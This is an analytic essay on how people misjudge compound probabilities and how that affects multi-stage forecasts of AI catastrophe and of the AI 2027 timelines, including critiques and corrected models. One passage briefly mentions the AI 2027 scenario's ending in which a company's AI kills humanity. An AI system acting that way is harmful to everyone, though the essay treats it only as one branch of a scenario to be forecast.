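Arguments about the multiple-stage fallacy are partly about how people estimate probabilities, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s. In most of their experiments, people judge how likely it is that several things will all happen, and they usually guess too high. Forecasters could multiply the separate probabilities instead, but this helps only if those probabilities are good, and the experiments provide much less evidence about that.

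### Guessing the total

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the series' probability to be closer to that of a single event than it was, overestimating the chance that all the events would happen and underestimating the chance that at least one would.

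In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) measured how large these errors are. He recruited volunteers through the University of Oregon's student newspaper and showed them sets of three spinners, each a disc with an arrow and a black sector. For each set, they estimated the chance that all three arrows would land on black.

| Chance of black on each spinner | True chance of three blacks | Average guess |
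|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% |

Fischhoff used 12 sets of three spinners, and 78% of the volunteers at least once rated all three landing on black as more likely than black on the least likely spinner alone, which is impossible. Trouble with small numbers can't be the whole explanation, because people also erred when he asked them to color in three blank spinners to give a 25% chance of three blacks. They made each black sector about 40% of the disc, which gives a 6.4% chance. Describing the spinners as a lottery, or as the chances that a toxic landfill leaks, exposes someone and makes them ill, didn't help much.

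The volunteers also estimated the chance that at least one of 12 single spinners would land on black if all were spun at once. Their average answer was 67%, though their own estimates for the individual spinners implied 99.6%. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda as a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. As Costello and Watts (2016) recount in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, more than 85% of participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". People make the same mistake when there is no story, although the usual explanation is that the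 longer statement sounds more like Linda. In one study that Costello and Watts describe, participants answered questions about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets, and they made the mistake as often as with questions like the one about Linda when the separate probabilities were the same.

These experiments support Carlsmith's worry that forecasters who make a single guess overlook how many things have to happen, but only when they are looking at the premises and guess the combined probability without multiplying. The experiments don't show that someone asked only for the chance of an AI catastrophe will guess too high. Fischhoff's volunteers judged small probabilities much better from one spinner with a thin black sector than from three spinners with wider ones. If a catastrophe could happen in any of a dozen ways, the experiments suggest that a direct guess will be too low.

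### Multiplying the parts

Fischhoff's volunteers judged single spinners quite accurately, so multiplying their separate answers would have given better estimates of the combined probability than their direct guesses. But they could judge each spinner by looking at how much of the disc was black. In Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny's *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013), people had to learn the probabilities from experience, which is closer to what forecasters do.

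In the first of two experiments, 29 students at the University of Basel watched a computer draw solid and striped marbles from five boxes. They then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and of drawing a particular pair from two boxes. On average, their estimates were three or four percentage points too high for single marbles and 17 or 18 points too high for pairs.

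The students underestimated high probabilities for single marbles and overestimated low ones, a pattern that matters a lot for chains. The average error was small because these errors largely canceled out. Two of the boxes held 95% solid marbles, and the samples contained exactly that share, but the students put the chance of drawing a solid marble from these boxes at 82% or 83%. They put the chance of drawing a striped one at 24% to 27%, when it was actually 5%.

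Errors in the individual estimates wouldn't cancel out in a chain. If six things must all happen and each is 95% likely, the probability of all six is 73.5%, but a forecaster who gave each one 83% would get only 32.7%. Overestimating the risk at each stage makes the total too high. Three stages with a true risk of 5% each have a total risk of 14.3%, but a forecaster who gave each one 24% would get 56%.

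This is the best experimental evidence here for Yudkowsky's claim that people assign too low a probability to likely steps. The underestimation shrank when people had more information. In the second experiment, 41 students saw 100 marbles from each box in every round. For a box with 85% colored marbles, the average estimate was 78% in one group and 83% in the other.

The group with the better estimates could see its own numbers for the single boxes while judging pairs. This reduced its average overestimate for pairs to 8 points, compared with 20 for students working from memory. But it didn't help everyone. In the last round, 8 of the 20 people in this group almost never rated a pair as more likely than the less likely of its two marbles, while 6 did so more than 90% of the time.

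### Why adding can work as well as multiplying

Nilsson and colleagues think that many people take a weighted average when they should multiply. In the version they tested, people add 80% of the lower probability to 20% of the higher one. For two events with chances of 50% and 80%, this gives 56%, while multiplying gives 40%. The averaging rule predicted answers better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 students working from memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their own estimates.

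In 2009 Peter Juslin, Håkan Nilsson and Anders Winman published simulations in which a computer estimated separate probabilities from small samples, so its estimates contained random errors, and then combined them by averaging and by multiplying. The averages were too high, but they correlated with the true probabilities of the combinations about as well as the products did. Someone who only needed to know which of two combinations was more likely would have done almost as well by averaging.

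An example with six factors shows why. Suppose each factor is 70% likely, so that the true product is 11.8%, and a forecaster's estimate of each is 10 points too high or too low, depending on a coin flip. If three are too high and three too low, the product is 11.1%, close to the true value. But it can be as low as 4.7% or as high as 26.2%, and its standard deviation is 4.2 points, or 36% of the true value, compared with an error of 14% in each factor. If the forecaster averages the six estimates instead, the standard deviation is about 6% of the average. Averaging reduces the random errors that multiplying magnifies, which can make up for its being the wrong rule.

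The average in this example is about 70%, though, while the true probability is 11.8%. Averaging may help to rank several dangers, but it can't measure how large any of them is.

The example also assumes that the six errors are independent. If one mood or mistaken belief pushes all six estimates the same way, the forecaster will always get either 4.7% or 26.2%. Adding more premises wouldn't help, because the errors would all be in the same direction and couldn't cancel out.

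Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) suggested presenting probabilities as logarithms, so that people could add instead of multiplying. This might help people who calculate in their heads. The forecasters who publish chains use calculators or simulations, so they combine their numbers correctly, and any bias must come from the numbers themselves or from the list of stages.

### Branches that nobody drew

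In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They used a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Their *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) describes the results.

Ninety-three students saw the whole tree and divided 100 cases of a car failing to start among the seven branches. Another 29 saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group had put 39% of failures on those three branches and 7.8% on "other", so the second group should have put about 47% on "other". It put only 14% there, and spread most of the failures from the missing branches among the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did only slightly better, putting 21.5% on "other"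 when they should have put 44.1%. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

Some of this may have been reasonable, because a person who sees a professional-looking diagram may assume that it includes the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested the tree's credibility as one of three possible explanations, along with ambiguity and how easily the missing causes come to mind.

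In forecasts of AI risk, a small allowance for "other routes", like the percentage point or two that Carlsmith considered adding, may therefore not be enough. Unlike mechanics, forecasters of AI risk have no complete tree to compare with.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" will usually seem more likely than "death from an accident". They called listing an event's components *unpacking*. Their evidence supported the predictions that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

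Every chain unpacks an outcome into several ways it could happen. Each of Carlsmith's six premises might fail, so his list gives readers six ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe, while Soares's fifteen hurdles give them fifteen ways for humanity to fail. If unpacking works here as it does in the experiments, Carlsmith's list will make catastrophe seem less likely and Soares's will make it seem more likely, even to readers who don't multiply the probabilities.

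### The pull toward equal shares

People who know little about a question tend to start by giving every possibility the same probability. Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that their answers stay too close to this starting point. The answers lean toward 50% each if an analyst divides the future into two possibilities, and toward 20% each if the analyst divides it into five.

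The wording of a question can change how people divide the possibilities. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, describe a 2003 study by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich that asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the next week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. In questions of this kind, 49% of those who got the second wording gave every possibility an equal share, compared with 19% of those who got the first. The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. After people read part of a recommendation letter, their median estimate of the candidate's chance of getting a job was 40% with one wording and 23% with the other.

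Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. Most of the results held up, but the effects were weaker, and people's choices between gambles showed no consistent effect. So the effect is probably real, but it depends on the situation.

For a yes-or-no question, Costello and Watts get the same result without assuming that people start from equal shares. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit, but sometimes misread an example. If they misread a share *d* of them, the average estimate of a true probability *P* is

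(1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*

If *d* is 10%, the formula moves every probability a fifth of the way toward 50%, so people will on average estimate a 90% chance as 82% and a 10% chance as 18%.

Suppose a forecaster's estimates always move a fifth of the way toward an equal split among the possible answers. The table gives the risk of catastrophe this forecaster would estimate by each of four methods. The first is to answer one yes-or-no question. The second is to divide the future into seven outcomes, one where all six premises hold and one for each premise that could fail first. The third is to estimate six equally likely premises separately and multiply the probabilities. The fourth is to do the same with six things that must go right to avoid catastrophe.

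| True risk | One yes-or-no question | Seven outcomes | Six steps to catastrophe | Six steps to survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 7% | 4% | 49% |
| 30% | 34% | 27% | 18% | 61% |
| 80% | 74% | 67% | 44% | 87% |

Although the size of the pull is invented, the example shows that the same slight reluctance to give extreme answers can turn a 30% risk into 18% or 61%, depending on which way the chain runs. The best method depends on the true risk. If it is 5%, the six steps to catastrophe give nearly the right answer, while the direct question gives almost three times the true figure. If it is 80%, the direct question does much better. So forecasters need some idea of the answer before they can tell whether a chain will improve on a direct guess.

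### Forecasts of real events

Events in the news are a better test than spinners and marbles, because forecasters have to decide which parts of a question matter. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes forecasting questions and later looks up the answers. It produced 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as court cases, government policy and diplomacy. On a subset, they tested whether having forecasts for a few smaller questions helped AI forecasters do better.

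Bosse and colleagues found that the smaller questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the full set and GPT-5 scored 0.149, so the gain was a bit more than half the difference between those two models.

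This is good evidence that breaking up a question can help, but it doesn't show that multiplying the probabilities does. The AI forecaster treated the smaller forecasts as extra information and then made an overall judgment, so it could ignore a bad one, whereas one mistaken premise in a chain changes the whole product. The smaller questions also meant more research, which might have improved the forecasts without any splitting.

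Choosing the right smaller questions is a separate problem. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name in advance the questions their forecasts would depend on. They then had models forecast each event many times and compared the forecasts to see where they actually disagreed. The study covered 59 college basketball games and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus.

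The predicted disagreements matched the real ones less often than they would have if paired at random. For example, a model predicted that forecasts of a basketball game would disagree about free throws, but one actual disagreement was over whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. For a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model predicted disagreement about the company's cash reserves, but the forecasts differed in how much weight they gave to a rival's recent bankruptcy.

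Part of the mismatch may arise because the predicted questions were often broad, while the real disagreements were often about particular facts. For the Metaculus events, the models also had to name the questions without the web searches used in the forecasts. But the models still did badly in the basketball test, where they had read the same scouting reports as the forecasters. Reber and colleagues used fairly small models and didn't test people, so it's unclear how well human experts would do. Anyone who writes down six premises before estimating their probabilities is making the same kind of guess about what will matter.

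There is less evidence on experienced human forecasters. Studies of people who had bet on soccer for at least ten years found that they converted odds into probabilities very accurately but had trouble combining those probabilities. The superforecasters estimated AI risk with and without Carlsmith's premises, but the two estimates were for different questions. Neither result shows how accurate a chain would be if an experienced forecaster built it with a calculator.

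### From marbles to AI

Forecasters could try to correct for the pull toward 50%. If it had moved each of Carlsmith's six answers a fifth of the way toward 50%, undoing this would raise his total only from 5.1% to 5.8%, because his four higher probabilities would rise but the two he put at 40% would fall to 37.5%. The same correction would lower Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for transformative AGI from 0.40% to 0.28%, mainly because their 16% for cheap computing would become 7.5%. (Both calculations cap probabilities at 100%.) Nobody knows whether these forecasters' answers had moved by that much, or at all. But a general reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't explain why either total is so low, because it would also have made their lowest numbers too high.

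Failing to condition on the earlier steps could have a much larger effect. In the earlier example of two equally likely kinds of world, ignoring the dependence between six premises lowered the combined probability from 26.6% to 4.7%. A forecaster who conditions properly but moves each answer a fifth of the way toward 50% would get about 17%.

The experiments with spinners and marbles can't show how often people fail to condition, because the events in them are independent. Drawing a solid marble from the black box doesn't change the probability of drawing one from the red box. In Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, a trillion-dollar AI failure would be a reason to reconsider how competent governments are, how hard alignment is and how quickly an AI could gain power. The students also had at least 40 marbles from each box to learn from, while no one has seen how the world responds to such a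 failure. If people lean toward equal shares most when they know least, they should do so most for the last premises, where the correct conditional probabilities may also be surprisingly high.

Researchers could run the kind of randomized comparison that the superforecasters' survey lacked, using events that need four or five related things to happen within a few months, such as a bill becoming law. Bosse and colleagues' system writes and resolves questions automatically, so testing AI forecasters on hundreds of such events would take little work. Human forecasters would need their own test, because an AI's conditional probabilities may be wrong in different ways from a person's.

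## AI 2027: adding up the gaps from superhuman coder to superintelligence

The forecast behind *AI 2027* mostly adds up lengths of time to estimate when something will happen, whereas most of the forecasts so far multiply probabilities to estimate whether it will happen at all.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming in March 2027, then its research, and has a superintelligence by December. Co-author Eli Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group didn't think there were good scenarios that played events all the way through. Two chains of milestones support the story's dates, one ending with the superhuman coder and the other running from there to superintelligence.

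### Seven gaps before the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic called the first chain "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. They counted the benchmark as saturated once AI averaged 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could score with eight hours per task. Lifland's 80% interval for the saturation date ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

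An AI that saturates RE-Bench could still be far from a superhuman coder. The benchmark's tasks take hours instead of months, require little knowledge of existing code, and let the AI check its score as it works. Lifland and Jurkovic listed six remaining obstacles, added a seventh for anything they had overlooked, and estimated how many months each would take to overcome. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

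| Gap | What AI can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Software projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Engineering complexity | The same, with over 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Feedback loops | The same, with no tests and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
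| Parallel projects | Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialization | The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | The same, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many AI agents as human engineers | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Other | Everything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |
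| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes the abilities from the rows above it, so each gap should cover only what AI still has to learn. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that AI would fall 1 to 18 months behind if it could no longer try a task many times and keep the best result. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 to cover work that is very hard to evaluate. He then multiplied by 10% to 50%, because an AI that could already manage huge coding projects would have learned to cope with a lot of poor feedback. He had the AI model o3-mini combine the three ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months. The last multiplication conditions this gap on the earlier ones, as a chain requires, but all three ranges are guesses.

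The months in the table are months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up its own development, so the later months of progress would take less calendar time. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so overall progress would be a little under five times as fast.

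The simulation also slows the growth of computing power and of the research workforce toward the end of the 2020s, and makes the date slightly earlier because companies have better models than the ones they release. The median arrival date for the superhuman coder was December 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. Lifland's overall forecast was 2030, because he thought the factors the model left out were more likely to delay the superhuman coder than to speed up its arrival.

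### Why the medians don't add up

Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, but that isn't the median for the whole chain, even before the speed-ups. His median for feedback loops is 6 months, with an interval from 0.8 to 45. Compared with the median, the fast end of that interval shortens the chain by about 5 months, while the slow end lengthens it by 39. If six gaps like this are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one falls in the slowest tenth of its distribution.

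Lifland's medians for the six lognormal gaps (all but the time horizon) add up to 24.5 months. If the gaps are independent, the median of their total is about 44 months, and the chance of crossing all six within 24.5 months is about one in five.

Now suppose all the gaps always fall at the same percentile, so that when one is at its 90th, the others are too. In half of all cases every gap is then below its median, and in the other half every gap is above it. The median total is therefore the sum of the medians, 24.5 months.

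The fast end changes even more. One case in ten takes 18 months or less if the gaps are independent, but 4.3 months or less if they move together. The slow end changes much less, because one very slow gap is enough to make the total time long.

Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7, which puts the median for these six gaps at about 30 months. Keeping Lifland's estimate for every gap but treating the gaps as independent would move the median more than a year later, at 2024's pace of progress, and make a very early arrival much less likely. For a scenario set in 2027, the correlation therefore matters about as much as the estimates for some of the gaps, and like them it is a matter of judgment.

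### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts in March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the AI 2027 scenario. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. After that is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median researcher at an AI company. The last milestone is superintelligence, which has a comparable lead in every kind of intellectual work.

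For each gap, AI 2027 first estimates how long human researchers would need to close it without help from AI and with a fixed amount of computing power. It then estimates how much AI would speed up the research at the beginning and end of the gap.

| Gap | Humans alone | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of no time at all, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
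| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. They gave a 25% chance that it would need new training that used no more computing power than before, which people would take about two years to develop. In the remaining 60% of cases, the training would need either much more computing power or a scientific advance first, and people would need about five years. Across all the cases where people would need any time, the median is four years.

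If humans would need *H* years, and the speed-up rises exponentially from *a* to *b* as the work progresses, the calendar time is

*H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With four years and a speed-up that goes from 5 to 25, this is 4 × 0.16 / 1.609, or about 0.4 years. The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about four months, so the superhuman researcher arrives in July 2027. The same formula turns the 19 years into 0.3 and the 95 years into 0.16.

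The 19 years come from assuming diminishing returns, with each doubling of total research improving AI researchers by the same factor. In the central case, automating the median researcher takes ten years' worth of research and reaching the superhuman one takes five more, so total research grows by a factor of 1.5. The next jump in ability is twice as large, so the total has to grow by that factor twice more, from 15 to 33.75, which takes about 19 years. If the step from median to superhuman takes ten years instead of five, the total goes from 10 to 20 and then has to double twice more, to 80. The next jump then takes 60 years, so doubling one gap roughly triples the next.

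The forecast depends heavily on how steeply the returns to research diminish. In the central case, AI researchers' abilities double about four times for every doubling of total research. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model of takeoff inspired parts of this one, estimated two doublings in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. Using 1.2 in the same formula, with the speed-ups unchanged, lengthens the second gap to about 520 years of human research, or eight calendar years instead of four months.

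Kokotajlo and Lifland thought Davidson's figures were too low because he mainly measured how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results. New algorithms may also achieve things that old ones couldn't with any amount of computing power. That is a fair point, but we can't tell from it how much higher the figures should be.

The speed-ups are uncertain too. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first by listing ways a superhuman coder would help, such as wasting less computing power on buggy experiments, and multiplying the benefits. This gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman researcher. They considered this too high and chose 25, based largely on small surveys of AI researchers.

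In one of those surveys, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5, but their estimates of its separate causes multiplied to about 14, perhaps because they exaggerated each benefit slightly or counted some of them twice. If the superhuman coder's speed-up of 5 is too high for the same reason, and the true figure is 3, the four years of human research would take 6.6 months instead of 4.8.

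The three median gaps total about nine months, which would put superintelligence in December 2027. The simulation's median is four months later, in April 2028, because the last two gaps can be extremely long. The story also uses December 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute such differences between the story and the forecast to changes they made to the forecast after settling the story's dates.

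Their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so in at least a tenth of the simulations, better software alone doesn't lead to superintelligence this century. They suspected the slow end was too slow. The model leaves out growth in computing power, which would shorten the gaps. It also uses a single number for each speed-up, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about those numbers.

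These gap estimates all assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so they can't simply be added to a later date. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that most of the barriers that could rule out a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also rule out a superhuman coder that year. If the coder does arrive that early, AI research is therefore probably fairly easy. An arrival in 2035 would suggest that AI research is harder, which is a reason to expect longer gaps, though companies would also have more computing power by then. A full distribution of arrival dates for superintelligence would need separate gap estimates for different coder arrival dates.

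### titotal's critique and the corrections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the first chain. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in detail that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

One objection was that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past scores, which predicted saturation in 2026, but their simulation used each forecaster's own guess at the date. The forecasters then had to guess what AI would be like on that date, including how fast it would be improving. titotal thought they should have started from the AI systems of 2025, which people could measure. The forecasters basically agreed, and said they had kept the step partly because they were short of time.

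titotal also found a gap that didn't fit with the ones before it. AI's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people. Lifland's estimate for engineering complexity assumed that time horizons would be doubling about every three months by then. But in many runs of the simulation the doublings sped up, and a typical run of this kind would have them down to 1.2 months by that point. In those runs, the engineering gap should have been shorter too. The forecasters replied that this might be true.

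The accelerating doublings were the most disputed part of the model. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months, not counting any help from AI. titotal pointed out that this total is the same for any starting time horizon, so an AI that could do only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes.

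The forecasters answered that an AI with a much shorter time horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on what the AI can already do. They also argued that the trend has to accelerate eventually, since an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no upper limit to its time horizon, but this doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Lifland's intuition was that it would become substantial once AI could do tasks lasting weeks or months, and he thought his curve probably rose too steeply before then. The dispute matters less for the chain of gaps than for Lifland and Jurkovic's other method, which simply extends the trend in time horizons, because in the chain the trend only has to reach tasks of about a month.

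titotal's most consequential discovery was a bug, which came to light when titotal ran the model backward. It implied that a few years earlier AI had made research slower than it would have been with no AI at all.

The bug was in how the code increased the speed-up over time. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and the superhuman coder will make it 8.5 times as fast. Lifland meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. Its halfway value is the geometric mean, 0.87, so research would be 1.87 times as fast. The code instead took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Fixing this alone made the median date from the time horizon method nine months later.

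Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted a larger correction. The original model hadn't properly allowed for research getting harder as people use up the easier ideas. In May 2025 Lifland changed it so that every doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. This delayed the median date from the chain of gaps by eight months. His other changes brought the total delay to 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030.

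Together, the corrections moved the time horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. A model whose median moves by more than two years under close checking can't support a precise date. The forecasters had never claimed much precision, and they argued that an imperfect model is still better than intuition alone. But most of the model's gap sizes come from intuition, so it mainly helps to show what those intuitions imply. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both chains and gave somewhat later dates.

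*Comments on AI 2027* discusses a more general objection, that people have often listed what AI still lacks, then found further gaps once it had crossed the ones on the list. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously a long way from superhuman coding, but accepts that the history is a warning. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for overlooked gaps, or 13% of the sum of his medians. Nobody knows whether that is too small, but the people who saw Fischhoff's incomplete fault tree greatly underestimated how much it had left out.

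### Checking the story against events

*AI 2027* makes many specific predictions, so the forecasters have been able to compare it with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later that year, the forecasters raised this estimate to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They thought the story's early-2026 section, on the automation of coding, had held up well, but that the mid-2026 section had done worse because China's government hadn't merged the country's AI projects as the story imagined.

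The comparison is with the story, which was faster than most of the forecasts behind it. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of that pace, it would arrive between about May and December 2027. Lifland's original median from the chain of gaps was December 2028, 44 months after publication, or 52% of the story's pace. Events were therefore behind the story but ahead of his median forecast, assuming progress continues at 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

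That assumption is doubtful, because progress in the story accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. In the first grading, AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted, far behind most other measures. If the speed-up stays low, progress will fall further behind in the story's later stages, which depend on it most.

This speed-up is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. The AI Futures Project said its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it was made before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By late 2025 the estimated speed-up had only reached the level the forecasters had originally assumed for the start of the year. They said it had clearly grown during 2025, but that they were very unsure of its size.

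The grading tests how well the forecasters predicted progress toward the first milestone. It provides little evidence about takeoff, because no one has yet observed how long it takes to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. The forecasters could be right about 2025 and 2026 and still be wrong by decades about the later gaps. For example, companies could build a superhuman coder in 2027 and then find that Davidson's lower figure for research returns was correct.

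### Dates without stage risks

Neither chain includes a probability of catastrophe. The first assumes that no catastrophe will occur, and the second estimates only how quickly AI improves. Even a perfect forecast of all the dates would not give the risk at each stage.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down, builds safer systems, and people survive. The endings are meant to show what could follow from different decisions, and having two of them doesn't imply a 50% chance of extinction. To calculate a risk from them, a forecaster would have to estimate the probability that the company keeps racing, the risk of catastrophe if it does, and the risk if it slows down, and the dates in the two chains don't provide any of these estimates.

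## The AI Futures Model: stages that share the same causes

AI 2027's forecasters estimated each gap separately and then chose a correlation to connect them. The AI Futures Model, which they published in December 2025, instead calculates the lengths of the gaps from one set of equations for how AI improves.

The central quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. More effective compute makes AI better at research, which speeds up improvements to the software and so raises effective compute again. Every milestone is a point on the same curve of effective compute over time. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain parameter, such as how quickly researchers run out of easy ideas, and calculates the curve from the present onward. If easy ideas run out quickly in a simulation, coding takes longer to automate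 and the gaps between later milestones tend to be longer too, even if nobody has specified a correlation between them.

### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

The AI Futures Project divides the curve into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. In the original version, the forecaster guesses what time horizon an AC would need, and the model extends METR's measurements to find how much effective compute that would take. The arrival date then depends on how fast computing power and the research workforce grow, and on how much AI helps with its own development. The forecasters expect growth in both computing power and the workforce to slow.

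The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers obsolete. Unlike in AI 2027, the SAR doesn't have to be faster and more numerous than the best human researchers. A company with an Automated Coder can run experiments sooner, but it still has to choose good ones. In the model, this skill is *research taste*, which includes setting research directions and learning from results. The stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if the Automated Coder already has good taste, or if taste improves quickly as effective compute grows.

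In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. Faster coding matters less and less, because experiments need computing power and the company has a limited amount. The fastest takeoffs therefore come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

Whether progress accelerates from better taste alone depends on two numbers. Each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one harder, so that it needs 2^β times as much research. But the same doubling also improves the AI's taste, which multiplies the research it gets done by 2^*m*. If *m* is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The ratio between the lengths of successive doublings in AI's speed-up of research is

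*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1)

With Lifland's median parameters, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248. Each doubling of efficiency makes the next one about 24% harder, but better taste adds only about 19% to research. This makes *b* about 1.2, so each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. Ten doublings therefore take 26 times as long as the first one, compared with 3.2 times for the *b* of about 0.7 in AI 2027's takeoff forecast.

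Takeoff in the model is faster than the first figure suggests, because companies keep adding computing power and automated coding still helps a little. Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste in choosing experiments improves. The forecasters based this estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability at other skills, which is indirect evidence.

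### Do early arrival and fast takeoff go together?

In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, better taste alone is enough to make successive doublings faster. The acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027's median case in 17% of all these simulations, but in 35% of those that reach the superhuman coder in 2027. Multiplying the chance of a 2027 superhuman coder by 17% would therefore give only about half the correct probability of getting both that coder and such strong acceleration.

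These percentages describe how strongly progress accelerates, and the length of takeoff also depends on the growth of computing power. The model gives a 38% chance that getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than AI 2027's median. (It is a coincidence that this is also 38%.)

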